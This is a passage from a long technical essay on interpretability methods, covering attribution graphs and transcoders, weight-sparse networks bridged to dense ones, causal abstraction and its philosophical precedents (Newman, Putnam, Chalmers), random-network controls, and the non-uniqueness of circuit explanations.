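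With these held fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. The researchers draw the contributions as an attribution graph. The nodes are active features, tokens, errors and possible outputs, and the weight of an edge from feature s to feature t is

```
edge weight = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)
```

For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter and ends at features that promote "DAG". The full graph is far larger. A pruning program typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, and the researchers then group similar features by hand.

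The exact agreement is not evidence that the features are right. For example, a transcoder for the XOR network might have only the feature f1. On the input (0, 1) it outputs 0 and the network outputs 1, so the error term is 1, and adding it gives perfect agreement. A transcoder with no features would also agree perfectly, because the error term would supply the entire output. If x1 then changes to 1 while the error term stays fixed, the local model still outputs 1, but the network outputs 0.

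Error terms therefore make the local replacement model match the network on one prompt by adding back whatever the readable parts missed. Ameisen and colleagues compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and departs from it further away. A local replacement model, which takes part of its output from the network itself, is best understood as a hypothesis about how the network responds near one prompt.

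Two scores measure how much the features contribute. The replacement score is the share of the influence from prompt to output that passes through features rather than errors. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902 over 100 prompts, which are 0.04 and 0.008 higher than those of Per-Layer TopK with the same number of active features. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. At a replacement score of 0.8, a fifth of the influence still passes through errors, which nobody can read. Both scores depend on the target network and the prompts, so these figures don't rank the methods.

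The averages also don't show complete failures. When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling and it refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

The replacement model also takes its attention patterns, frozen, from the original network. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the next word is "Sally" because an attention head finds the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph shows only that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show how the head found that word, which is the interesting part, because the attention pattern is frozen.

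### Perturbing the original

To test a graph, Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature's contribution in the original network and checked whether later features and the output responded as the graph predicted. They usually reversed the sign of a group of features instead of setting the features to zero.

For "36+59=", the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, whose last digit is what 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but it produced 91. The tens digit stayed the same both times, so the results support the separation of the paths more strongly than the exact arithmetic.

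In a broader test, the researchers removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time. The influence that the graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is a strong result, but Ameisen and colleagues note that the set-up almost guarantees the direct effects. The knock-on effects are more informative, for example whether suppressing A weakens C when the graph connects them only through B. In the case studies, they also tried several layers for each intervention and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes success more likely.

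The hardest test was to make the same change in the local model and the original, then compare their responses. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the response. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, although they reproduce the original's outputs more often.

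### A sparse network joined to a dense one

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained new networks on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand remains, so each neuron has few enough connections for a person to follow.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and for each one searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense networks of similar ability. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a very long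 list would dilute the average and make the network close the wrong number of brackets. The network made this error, and so did dense networks of similar ability.

A sparse network trained in this way is not yet a model of any dense network. To make it one, Gao and colleagues trained it together with bridges, which are state maps that run in both directions. Before every attention layer and every MLP, an encoder translates the dense network's activations into the sparse network's, and a decoder translates them back. The dense network stays fixed while training reduces the sum of three kinds of error:

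1. the sparse network's errors in predicting the next token;
2. the difference between translated activations and the actual ones, in each direction;
3. the difference between the dense network's output and that of a hybrid run, which starts in one network, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other.

The second and third terms train the model and the state map together until the diagram between the two networks approximately commutes. Since this training aims for a good match on ordinary text, independent evidence has to come from interventions.

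Gao and colleagues report two experiments, both on the same four-layer dense network. In the first, they gave the networks a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed one activation in the sparse network to look as it would after a single quotation mark, and sent the change across the bridge to the dense network. The dense network's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In the second, they changed an activation that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the probability of a colon rose by a smaller amount. They picked both activations by hand and call the results preliminary. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense ones of equal ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect to explain a whole frontier model in this way, and suggest training a bridged model on one important behaviour, such as deception.

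Later work has examined the sparse networks more than the bridges. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduces the main results but presents four lines of evidence that the pruning method produces unfaithful circuits. If that is right, the circuit may already misrepresent the sparse network before any bridge is used.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many single weights a person could understand. They deleted a weight and had a language model write a rule for the contexts in which the deletion mattered. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only everywhere else undid at most 25%. On text not used to write the rules, the rules for 15% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse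 network reliably passed, as did 9.6% in another sparse network, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense networks. Sparse networks are easier to read, but most of their non-zero weights still have no short description.

Other researchers try to do without a second network. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, aim to extract circuits from a dense network's own weights. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders provide, and trace circuits through the neurons directly. Ameisen and colleagues, however, had found that neurons did much worse than transcoder features on their measures. If neurons turn out to be good enough, researchers won't need an imitation network, whose mechanism could differ from the original's.

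### The original's mechanism or a second one?

Olah built a case in which a transcoder learns a mechanism that the target network does not have. The network computes the absolute value of each entry of its input separately. When one particular input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature that responded to that whole input and produced the whole answer, because its training penalises one active feature less than three. Olah removed this feature by also training the transcoder to match how the network's outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. He presents this as a preliminary result on a toy problem.

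Cross-layer transcoders can diverge more from the network's computation because they can skip layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (a 2026 conference paper, also a LessWrong post) tests this on a network with hand-set weights that computes "(a XOR b) and (c XOR d)", where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer detects whether each pair differs, and the second checks whether both do. The trained transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 inputs without ever activating a second-layer feature. It had learned a lookup table in which four first-layer features each recognise one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true".

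The loss encourages features to write to many layers. If the outputs are of equal size, an active feature that writes to N layers incurs only about √N times the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, whereas N separate features would incur N times the penalty.

A reader of the post argued that such a difference matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers replied that two procedures, such as two ways of multiplying, can agree on every input and still be different. Their own network is an example. One can write a lookup table for it as the sum of four units such as max(0, a − b + c − d − 3). This sum equals the two-layer network's output for all inputs between −1 and 1, not just the original 16. But on the input (1, −1, 1, −1), setting the first layer's results to zero changes the network's output from 1 to 0, while the lookup table still gives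 1 because it never uses those results. The reader's position is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict outputs, but not for someone who plans to edit the network.

The evidence from real language models is less conclusive. The researchers studied how Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, completes the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" from a standard software licence. Transcoders trained for single layers suggested that the model combines general features for present-tense verbs with a little memorisation, while a cross-layer transcoder suggested memorisation alone. The verb features were also active on 11 of 20 newly written lists of verbs and on none of 20 control texts, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". This favours the first account, but the researchers concede that they don't know the true mechanism and that the second account could be right.

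One recommended test for a real network is to block the first of two layers from passing its output to the second and check whether the behaviour persists. It should persist if the layers merely reinforce the same feature, but not if the second layer builds on the first one's result. Networks with readable neurons allow another check. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only a few neurons per MLP are active at a time, most of them with a single recognisable meaning. Researchers can train transcoders or autoencoders on such a model and compare the resulting features with the neurons the model actually uses.

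## When a mapping is too easy to find

The state map between a network and a model might be a rotation, or it might be a long table with a separate entry for every activation. If any map is allowed, researchers can match almost any network with almost any algorithm that gives the same outputs, so a match is not evidence that the network works as the algorithm does. Philosophers ran into this problem twice before anyone studied it in neural networks.

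### Newman's objection to Russell

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the physical world. He thought we infer from the relations among our experiences that physical things stand in some relations with the same pattern, but know nothing else about those things or relations. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that we would then know hardly anything, because any collection with the right number of things has relations with that pattern.

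The reason is that, in logic, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation. Take the grandfather, his daughter and her son again, with the relation "is a descendant of", and a drawer that contains a spoon, a candle and a key. Let R be the set of pairs (spoon, candle), (candle, key) and (spoon, key). Pairing the son with the spoon, the daughter with the candle and the grandfather with the key gives an isomorphism. The statement "the things in the drawer stand in some relation with the structure of this family" is therefore true, but we learn from it only that the drawer contains three things.

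Russell conceded Newman's point in a letter. A claim about structure is more informative if it specifies the relation. Anyone can check which of two books has fewer pages, whereas R is a list we wrote to get the match. Newman considered limiting the claim to real or important relations, but saw no way to explain this limit in terms of structure alone.

### Putnam's argument about automata

Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule that determines the next state. Suppose the automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and the physical system is a rock that we watch for four minutes.

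1. Outside influences, such as the gravity of moving bodies, constantly affect the rock. Putnam argues that it therefore never returns to exactly the same physical state.
2. Let s1, s2, s3 and s4 be the sets of physical states that the rock passes through in the first, second, third and fourth minute. No two of these sets overlap.
3. Define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4".
4. The rock is then in A for the first minute, in B for the second, in A for the third and in B for the fourth, just like the automaton.
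5. Given the laws of physics and the rock's surroundings, its state in one minute determines its state in the next. Putnam therefore counts the transitions from A to B and back as causal.

We can map the same physical states to a different automaton just by grouping them differently. Like Newman's R, the grouping is a list that someone writes to get the result they want.

An automaton with inputs and outputs is harder to find in a rock, because the rock would have to produce the right output for each input. Putnam accepted this limit, but argued that any system that does produce the right outputs implements every automaton with the same inputs and outputs, whatever happens inside the system.

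### Chalmers's reply

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's grouping covers only the states the rock actually went through. An automaton's rule also covers states that a particular run never reaches. If the rock had started in a different physical state, the grouping might not assign it any automaton state. Chalmers required an implementation to support counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened under other conditions.

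He also showed that this requirement is too weak by itself. Suppose a system contains a clock, which reliably moves through new states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting can stand for a different initial state of the automaton, and each combination of dial setting and clock reading can stand for the state the automaton would have reached by that time. This grouping gets every counterfactual right for any automaton without inputs, even though the clock and dial compute nothing of interest.

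Chalmers therefore also required the system to have separate parts. In his combinatorial-state automata, a state is a list of values, and each value can depend on several of the previous ones. A system that implements such an automaton needs a distinct part for each entry in the list, and these parts must affect one another as the automaton's transition rule specifies for every combination of values. Very few systems meet these requirements for any given complex automaton.

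Constructive abstraction includes both requirements. Interventions test the counterfactuals, and each variable has its own group of neurons. But when researchers first rotate a layer's activations, as in distributed alignment search (DAS), the separate parts are coordinates of the rotated activations. How much the requirement of separate parts rules out then depends on which transformations we allow.

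### A theorem for neural networks

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any reversible map, applied to one layer at a time. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions. As usual, they counted only interventions with values that arise from real inputs.

1. One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
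2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the hidden states preserve the input.
3. For every layer and every possible output, some setting of the layer's activations produces that output.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

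The last condition is the limit Putnam accepted for automata with inputs and outputs. The algorithm and the network must give the same outputs, but the theorem places almost no restriction on how the algorithm computes them.

The second condition fails for the original XOR network, which gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same hidden activations. Larger networks seem to lose less information about their inputs. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random initial weights preserves its input with probability 1, ignoring rounding. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

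The XOR network meets all five conditions if we add the idle unit h3 = max(0, x1 − x2). We can then build a map under which the network "implements" the model that compares copies of x1 and x2. First we number the four inputs from 0 to 3 and write each input's number into all three new coordinates.

| Input | Hidden units (h1, h2, h3) | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
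| 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 3, 3, 3 |

The first coordinate stands for the model's copy of x1, which is 1 if the number is 2 or 3. The second stands for the copy of x2, which is 1 if the number is 1 or 3. The third is spare.

We take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and swap the first coordinate. This gives (2, 1, 1), which no input produces. We have to map this triple back to some setting of the hidden units, and we are free to choose which. In the model, both copies are now 1, so its output is 0. We choose an unused setting for which the network also outputs 0, such as h1 = 0, h2 = 1 and h3 = 5, where y = −2. There are 60 mixed triples like this one, and if we treat them all the same way, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. The network still never compares x1 with x2, since we made that comparison ourselves when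 we filled in the map.

The general proof uses the same trick. A single real number can encode which input the network received, so every coordinate can contain enough information to determine any variable. Swaps produce mixed codes, but only as many as there are whole numbers. Far more activations lead to any given output, because a small enough change to an activation leaves the output the same, so there is always an unused activation that gives the desired output. The proof goes through the network layer by layer, using the spare coordinate to carry the values of earlier variables forward.

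The construction satisfies Chalmers's requirements only formally. Each variable has its own coordinate, but every coordinate contains the whole input. The counterfactuals are correct because the person who built the map chose the answers in advance.

### Maps for untrained networks

A proof that a map exists does not mean that it can be found from examples, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. The simplest used the neurons as they were, the second was linear (in effect a rotation), and the third was a non-linear, reversible neural network whose size they could vary.

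The first experiment used the hierarchical equality task, with a target network that had three hidden layers of 16 units. With linear maps, the IIA of the obvious algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, as it had in the original DAS experiments. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher could reach different conclusions about where the network stores its intermediate results, depending on the kind of map.

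Even in untrained networks with random weights, the most complex map reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80%, where guessing would give about 50%.

Language models gave a more extreme result on indirect object identification. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and an algorithm with a single variable, which records whether the repeated name was the first or the second of the two. The algorithm outputs the other name. With a non-linear map, IIA was 100% for untrained models of every size. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters ever learn the task. The two smaller models had a lower IIA after training than before.

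The theorem doesn't cover the untrained networks, because they don't solve the task. The maps must have learned to solve it from their own training examples. Checking fidelity would reveal this immediately, because the algorithm gives the right name when nothing is swapped, while an untrained model does not reliably do so. A high IIA therefore means little unless the researcher also reports fidelity. But when a trained network solves the task, fidelity is high whether or not the map is contrived.

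The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only during training. Linear maps had nearly perfect scores only for the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's accuracy did. Training therefore seems to put the relevant information into a form that simpler maps can use.

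Not every search succeeded, though a contrived map may exist even when a search can't find it in practice. One algorithm for hierarchical equality copies the first object and does the rest in a single step, and its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million examples it never exceeded 55%. They concluded that the map was too small to memorise that many.

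Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, while those who allow any map can find any variable they look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

### Which maps to allow

Requiring the map to be linear is the most common limit, and it is enough to exclude the comparison from the XOR network with three hidden units. With a linear map, the value of y after a swap is a sum p + q. Here p is what the swapped part contributes, which depends only on the source, and q is what everything else contributes, which depends only on the base. Let S0 and S1 be sources with x1 = 0 and x1 = 1, and let B0 and B1 be bases with x2 = 0 and x2 = 1. If the network compared x1 with x2, all of the following would be true:

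```
p(S0) + q(B1) > 0.5      p(S1) + q(B0) > 0.5
p(S0) + q(B0) ≤ 0.5      p(S1) + q(B1) ≤ 0.5
```

The first line adds up to more than 1 and the second to at most 1, but both contain the same four terms, so no linear map will do. This is Minsky and Papert's result about XOR again. A linear map cannot perform the comparison, and neither can the output unit, so the hidden layer would have had to do it. (The argument fails for the earlier layers of a deep network, where non-linear steps follow the swap.)

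Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, mention another reason to favour linear maps. If a linear map can extract some information, later parts of the system can probably extract it easily too. But linearity is an assumption about how networks encode information, and it is sometimes false. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that some stored each symbol as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude. No linear map separates the positions, so a researcher restricted to linear maps would miss variables these networks use. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

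In the Pythia experiments, the IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the language model's own accuracy, which suggests that even these maps had learned some of the task. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take the linear results as evidence that the model encodes the variable linearly, but admitted they could not justify this formally.

A complexity budget would permit non-linear maps but count their size against them. The map for the XOR network needs 60 hand-picked entries to explain a network with 13 weights and biases, which is clearly too many. The right limit for trained maps is less clear. Researchers had the same difficulty with probes, since a large enough probe can learn a task by itself. They proposed testing whether a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or measuring the length of the description it requires. According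 to Sutter and colleagues, researchers never resolved the debate.

Any single cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, but researchers can report how IIA changes with the size of the map. For the largest Pythia model, the smaller maps showed a difference between the trained and untrained versions, but the eight-layer map did not. The comparison still depends on the type of map, because a function that is simple for one type may be complicated for another.

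The remaining proposal is to test the map on new inputs. The input (0.9, 0.2) gives the XOR network the hidden activations 1.1, 0.1 and 0.7. Our table has no entry for these activations, but the map for the model with two logic gates translates them to OR = 1 and AND = 0, and the model correctly predicts an output of 1.

The difficulty of this test depends on how the new inputs differ from the training inputs. The untrained language models got perfect scores on a test that was too easy, because the prompts were new but the names in them had appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, IIA on the test set was low.

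Geiger and colleagues put most weight on generalisation, because people usually want to use an explanation to predict behaviour they haven't yet observed. They imagine a child who solves the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces. If she does so by checking whether each pair matches, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, we should conclude that the internal state we took to mean "same" covers only a limited range of things. They also cite work by Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how well a language model would do on variants of a task, such as asking whether a price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira lies between two numbers.

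When a map fails on new inputs, the map may be contrived, or the network may handle those inputs differently. Checking whether the network still solves the task can help distinguish these cases. If the network does still solve it, we have some reason to blame the map, but the network could also have switched to a second method.

### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm even when the map between them is completely unrestricted. The map provides control, because every intervention on the algorithm corresponds to a change to the network with the matching effect. They treat whether the algorithm explains the network well as a separate question.

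They illustrate this with two circuits for hierarchical equality. In the natural one, two gates each check whether one pair of inputs matches, and a third compares their results. The rival circuit has the same first gate, but its second gate computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies that answer. No gate in the rival checks the second pair on its own, but we can still recover that result, because the second pair matches exactly when the rival's first two gates give the same output. So there is a reversible translation between the circuits.

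Intervening on the translated variables is awkward. To make the rival behave as if the first pair did not match, an engineer has to fix the first gate at 0 and rewire the second so that it outputs 1 when the second pair differs. Many people would deny that the rival carries out the natural algorithm. Geiger and colleagues trace this intuition to our standards for good explanation, since the natural algorithm may be a poor guide to what the rival would do with new kinds of input or after further training.

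This is plausible for the rival circuit, where one short rule recovers the missing variable. It is less convincing for our map of the XOR network. Setting the hidden units to 0, 1 and 5 forces the output to 0, but we chose that setting because we already knew its effect. Anyone who knows which activations lead to which outputs can control the output this way without any hypothesis about the network's algorithm.

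Others would exclude contrived maps altogether, either by requiring the network's parts to be natural or by relying on an independent theory of what its states represent. The first option raises Newman's difficulty again, since it requires an account of what makes a part natural. Geiger and colleagues point out that both options need support from outside a purely interventionist account of explanation.

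### The same method on a random network

Researchers can also check the method itself by applying it where there is nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

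*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model from Google, with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some activation patterns correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual significance threshold. Correcting for multiple tests removes such correlations, but it doesn't remove an effect that is far above chance and just as large in a random network. The paper therefore recommends running the same method on a copy of the target network with randomised weights and comparing the results. For probes, this control removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects substantially smaller.

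The eight-layer map for Pythia fails the control because IIA is about as high before training as after it. The score is therefore no evidence for the algorithm, though the failed control doesn't refute the algorithm either.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders also find readable features in random networks. This may be because a random network still passes on differences between the words it receives, so a feature can respond to a recognisable group of words even though the network has learned nothing. Features in a trained network may still be products of training, but showing this requires a measurement on which trained and random networks differ.

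For comparison, a researcher can randomise the whole network, randomise a single block of layers, apply a random rotation to the activations, or use a copy from partway through training. Randomising one block helps to show whether a result depends on what that block has learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the correction of such artefacts "a low bar". The control guards against results that the method, the data or the architecture would produce without any training, but a wrong model can still pass it. For example, the rule "OR and AND differ" has an IIA of 94% on the XOR network. Most random settings of the weights would not compute XOR, so the rule would probably score higher on the working network than on random ones, even though it is wrong about the working network.

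The control also can't correct a claim that goes beyond the measurement. A probe may detect a concept more easily in a trained network than in a random one, even if the trained network never uses the concept. If two incompatible algorithms both fit the trained network and neither fits a random one, the control gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

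## When several models fit equally well

When two explanations both fit a trained network and fail to fit random networks, researchers have to ask whether their criteria rule out all but one explanation, and whether the explanations that remain really disagree.

### Rivals and notational variants

Statisticians call an unknown quantity identifiable if data of a given kind would determine it. If two parcels are always weighed together, their total weight is identifiable, but their individual weights are not, however many times the weighing is repeated. Weighing one parcel alone as well would determine both. In interpretability, Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given set of criteria.

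They count two explanations as incompatible if both have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This excludes pairs in which one explanation is just a less detailed version of the other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lets researchers declare some differences harmless in advance, so an explanation can still count as unique if the alternatives differ from it only in those ways.

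Some differences are harmless because they concern only notation. For example, we could describe the hidden layer of the XOR network with a single variable s, the number of inputs that are 1, and read it off the pair (h1, h2):

| h1, h2 | OR | AND | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In every row, s = OR + AND, so the values of both gates can be worked out from s, and vice versa. The rule "output 1 when s is 1" is therefore the same as "OR and not AND". The two-gate model adds only the claim that h1 and h2 hold separate parts of the information, so it also predicts what happens when a researcher swaps h1 alone.

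The model that compares x1 with x2 is a real rival because it distinguishes the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the hidden layer does not, and relabelling cannot remove this difference.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

To find out how many explanations meet the usual criteria, Méloux and colleagues repeated their exhaustive search of a small XOR network on many other networks. Most were the same size, and each had learned a single logic gate such as AND or XOR. The team searched in two directions.

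Starting from the network, they ran each possible circuit alone, with everything else deleted, and kept the circuits that made no errors. They then listed, layer by layer, the logic gates that fit each unit's activations. Each complete set of compatible gates is one interpretation of the circuit.

Starting from the algorithm, they wrote formulas for the gate using AND, OR and NOT. XOR has 56 such formulas up to the depth they allowed. For each formula, they looked for its intermediate steps in every possible group of neurons, and kept the locations with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

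| What they counted | One XOR network | Average network |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that compute the gate alone | 85 | 52.3 |
| Readings per circuit | 535.8 | 2,270 |
| Algorithms with perfect IIA | 2 (only two tested) | 2.70 |
| Locations per algorithm | 159 for the two together | 2.84 |

The averages for circuits and readings are underestimates, because the larger study skipped circuits containing more than about 70% of the network. The single XOR network has unusually many locations, since the average network had about ten across all its algorithms. Still, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one location for exactly one algorithm, and none had exactly one reading. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations from 8 to 3,700.

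Not all of these are real rivals. In one network, four of the 56 formulas for XOR fitted perfectly. Two of them are

```
not (A and B)  and  (A or B)
not ( (A and B)  or  not (A or B) )
```

These formulas are logically the same, and their steps map to the same neurons. They differ only in where the negations appear, a kind of variation that Méloux and colleagues meant to exclude. The other two formulas also look like variants of each other, so this network seems to have two algorithms instead of four.

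Other explanations do disagree. One circuit in the same network has 24 readings. In half of them, one unit in the first hidden layer computes "not both" and another computes "neither", and in the other half the two units swap roles. This is possible because each unit's activation has a high, a middle and a low range, depending on how many inputs are 1. The gate a unit appears to compute depends on whether the researcher counts the middle range as 0 or 1. Further readings differ only on combinations of activations that no input produces, as "OR and not AND" and "OR and AND differ" do. An intervention could decide between those readings.

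It is uncertain how much of this carries over to large networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. But networks trained on several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, presumably because they had less spare capacity. A language model has to learn many more tasks than these networks, but it also has far more units.

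### Two pathways to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses an example to show why several circuits can fit and what would distinguish them. The input X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of A and B is 1. A circuit keeps some of the units and fixes the rest at 0.

On ordinary inputs, the circuit {A} makes no errors, because A is enough to pass X on to the output. The same is true of {B} and of {A, B}. The circuit with neither unit always outputs 0, so it is wrong with probability p. Three candidates are therefore equally faithful to the output.

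A common tie-breaker is to prefer the smallest circuit. This rules out {A, B}, the only candidate that includes both pathways, but leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no preference that treats the two alike can break the tie.

Suppose a researcher now sets one unit at a time to 0 or 1:

| Test | Network's Y | {A} predicts | {B} predicts | {A, B} predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
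| X = 0, set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only {A, B} is right every time. If at least one explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that do. Dropping questions can only enlarge that set, so it can't make an explanation identifiable. The interventions were easy to choose here because we knew about both pathways. In a large network, a second pathway may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it.

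Language models seem to contain parts that can replace one another. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three small language models two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower?" For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone (which country the tower is in). In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the answer to the first step above the final answer, for example "France" above "Paris". Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

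Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preference, so a report that named only one would have missed the other. For these subsets, he compared only the scores the model gave the two answers and didn't check what text it would write. Activations from unrelated questions also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect is probably disruption. The two subsets may both interfere with the correct answer without both carrying the word "France".

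### The analyst's choices

Two careful researchers may also find different circuits because they use different settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much this matters for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. He varied seven choices and took every option from published software:

1. the formula that scores how important each connection is;
2. what replaces the activations outside the circuit;
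3. how to alter the prompts that supply replacement values;
4. the measure of how well a circuit performs;
5. the threshold for accepting a circuit;
6. the wording of the prompts;
7. the random seed, which determines the sample of prompts.

One of the seven scoring formulas crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them, no circuit reached the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and the circuits had little in common. The median pair shared only 4% of the connections found in either circuit.

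A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contribute most to the behaviour and how many components take part. A company might file this sort of statement under the European Union's AI Act. Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers, and the second most common to a few components in late layers.

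Much of this disagreement is about circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections, and left size out of the statement, pairs disagreed 27% of the time. Random circuits of matching size disagreed 38% of the time, so the discovered circuits contain some information about where in the network the computation happens. No single setting accounted for the rest of the disagreement. Even if everyone used the same performance measure, the most influential of the seven choices, the full statements would still differ for 59% of pairs.

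Circuits with different connections might still do the same thing, so Mahale checked whether they succeeded on the same prompts. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but given how often each circuit is right, they would agree almost that often by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015, so the circuits were not interchangeable.

But many of the circuits were poor explanations. A third had only ten connections, and circuits of that size got barely half the prompts right. They were counted because they reached the threshold on whichever performance measure the combination used. The study therefore shows that published settings can lead to very different results, but not that thousands of circuits explain the behaviour equally well. However, kappa also stayed below 0.05 for larger circuits, which were right far more often. Mahale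 tested one model on one task and plans to repeat the study on a second model.

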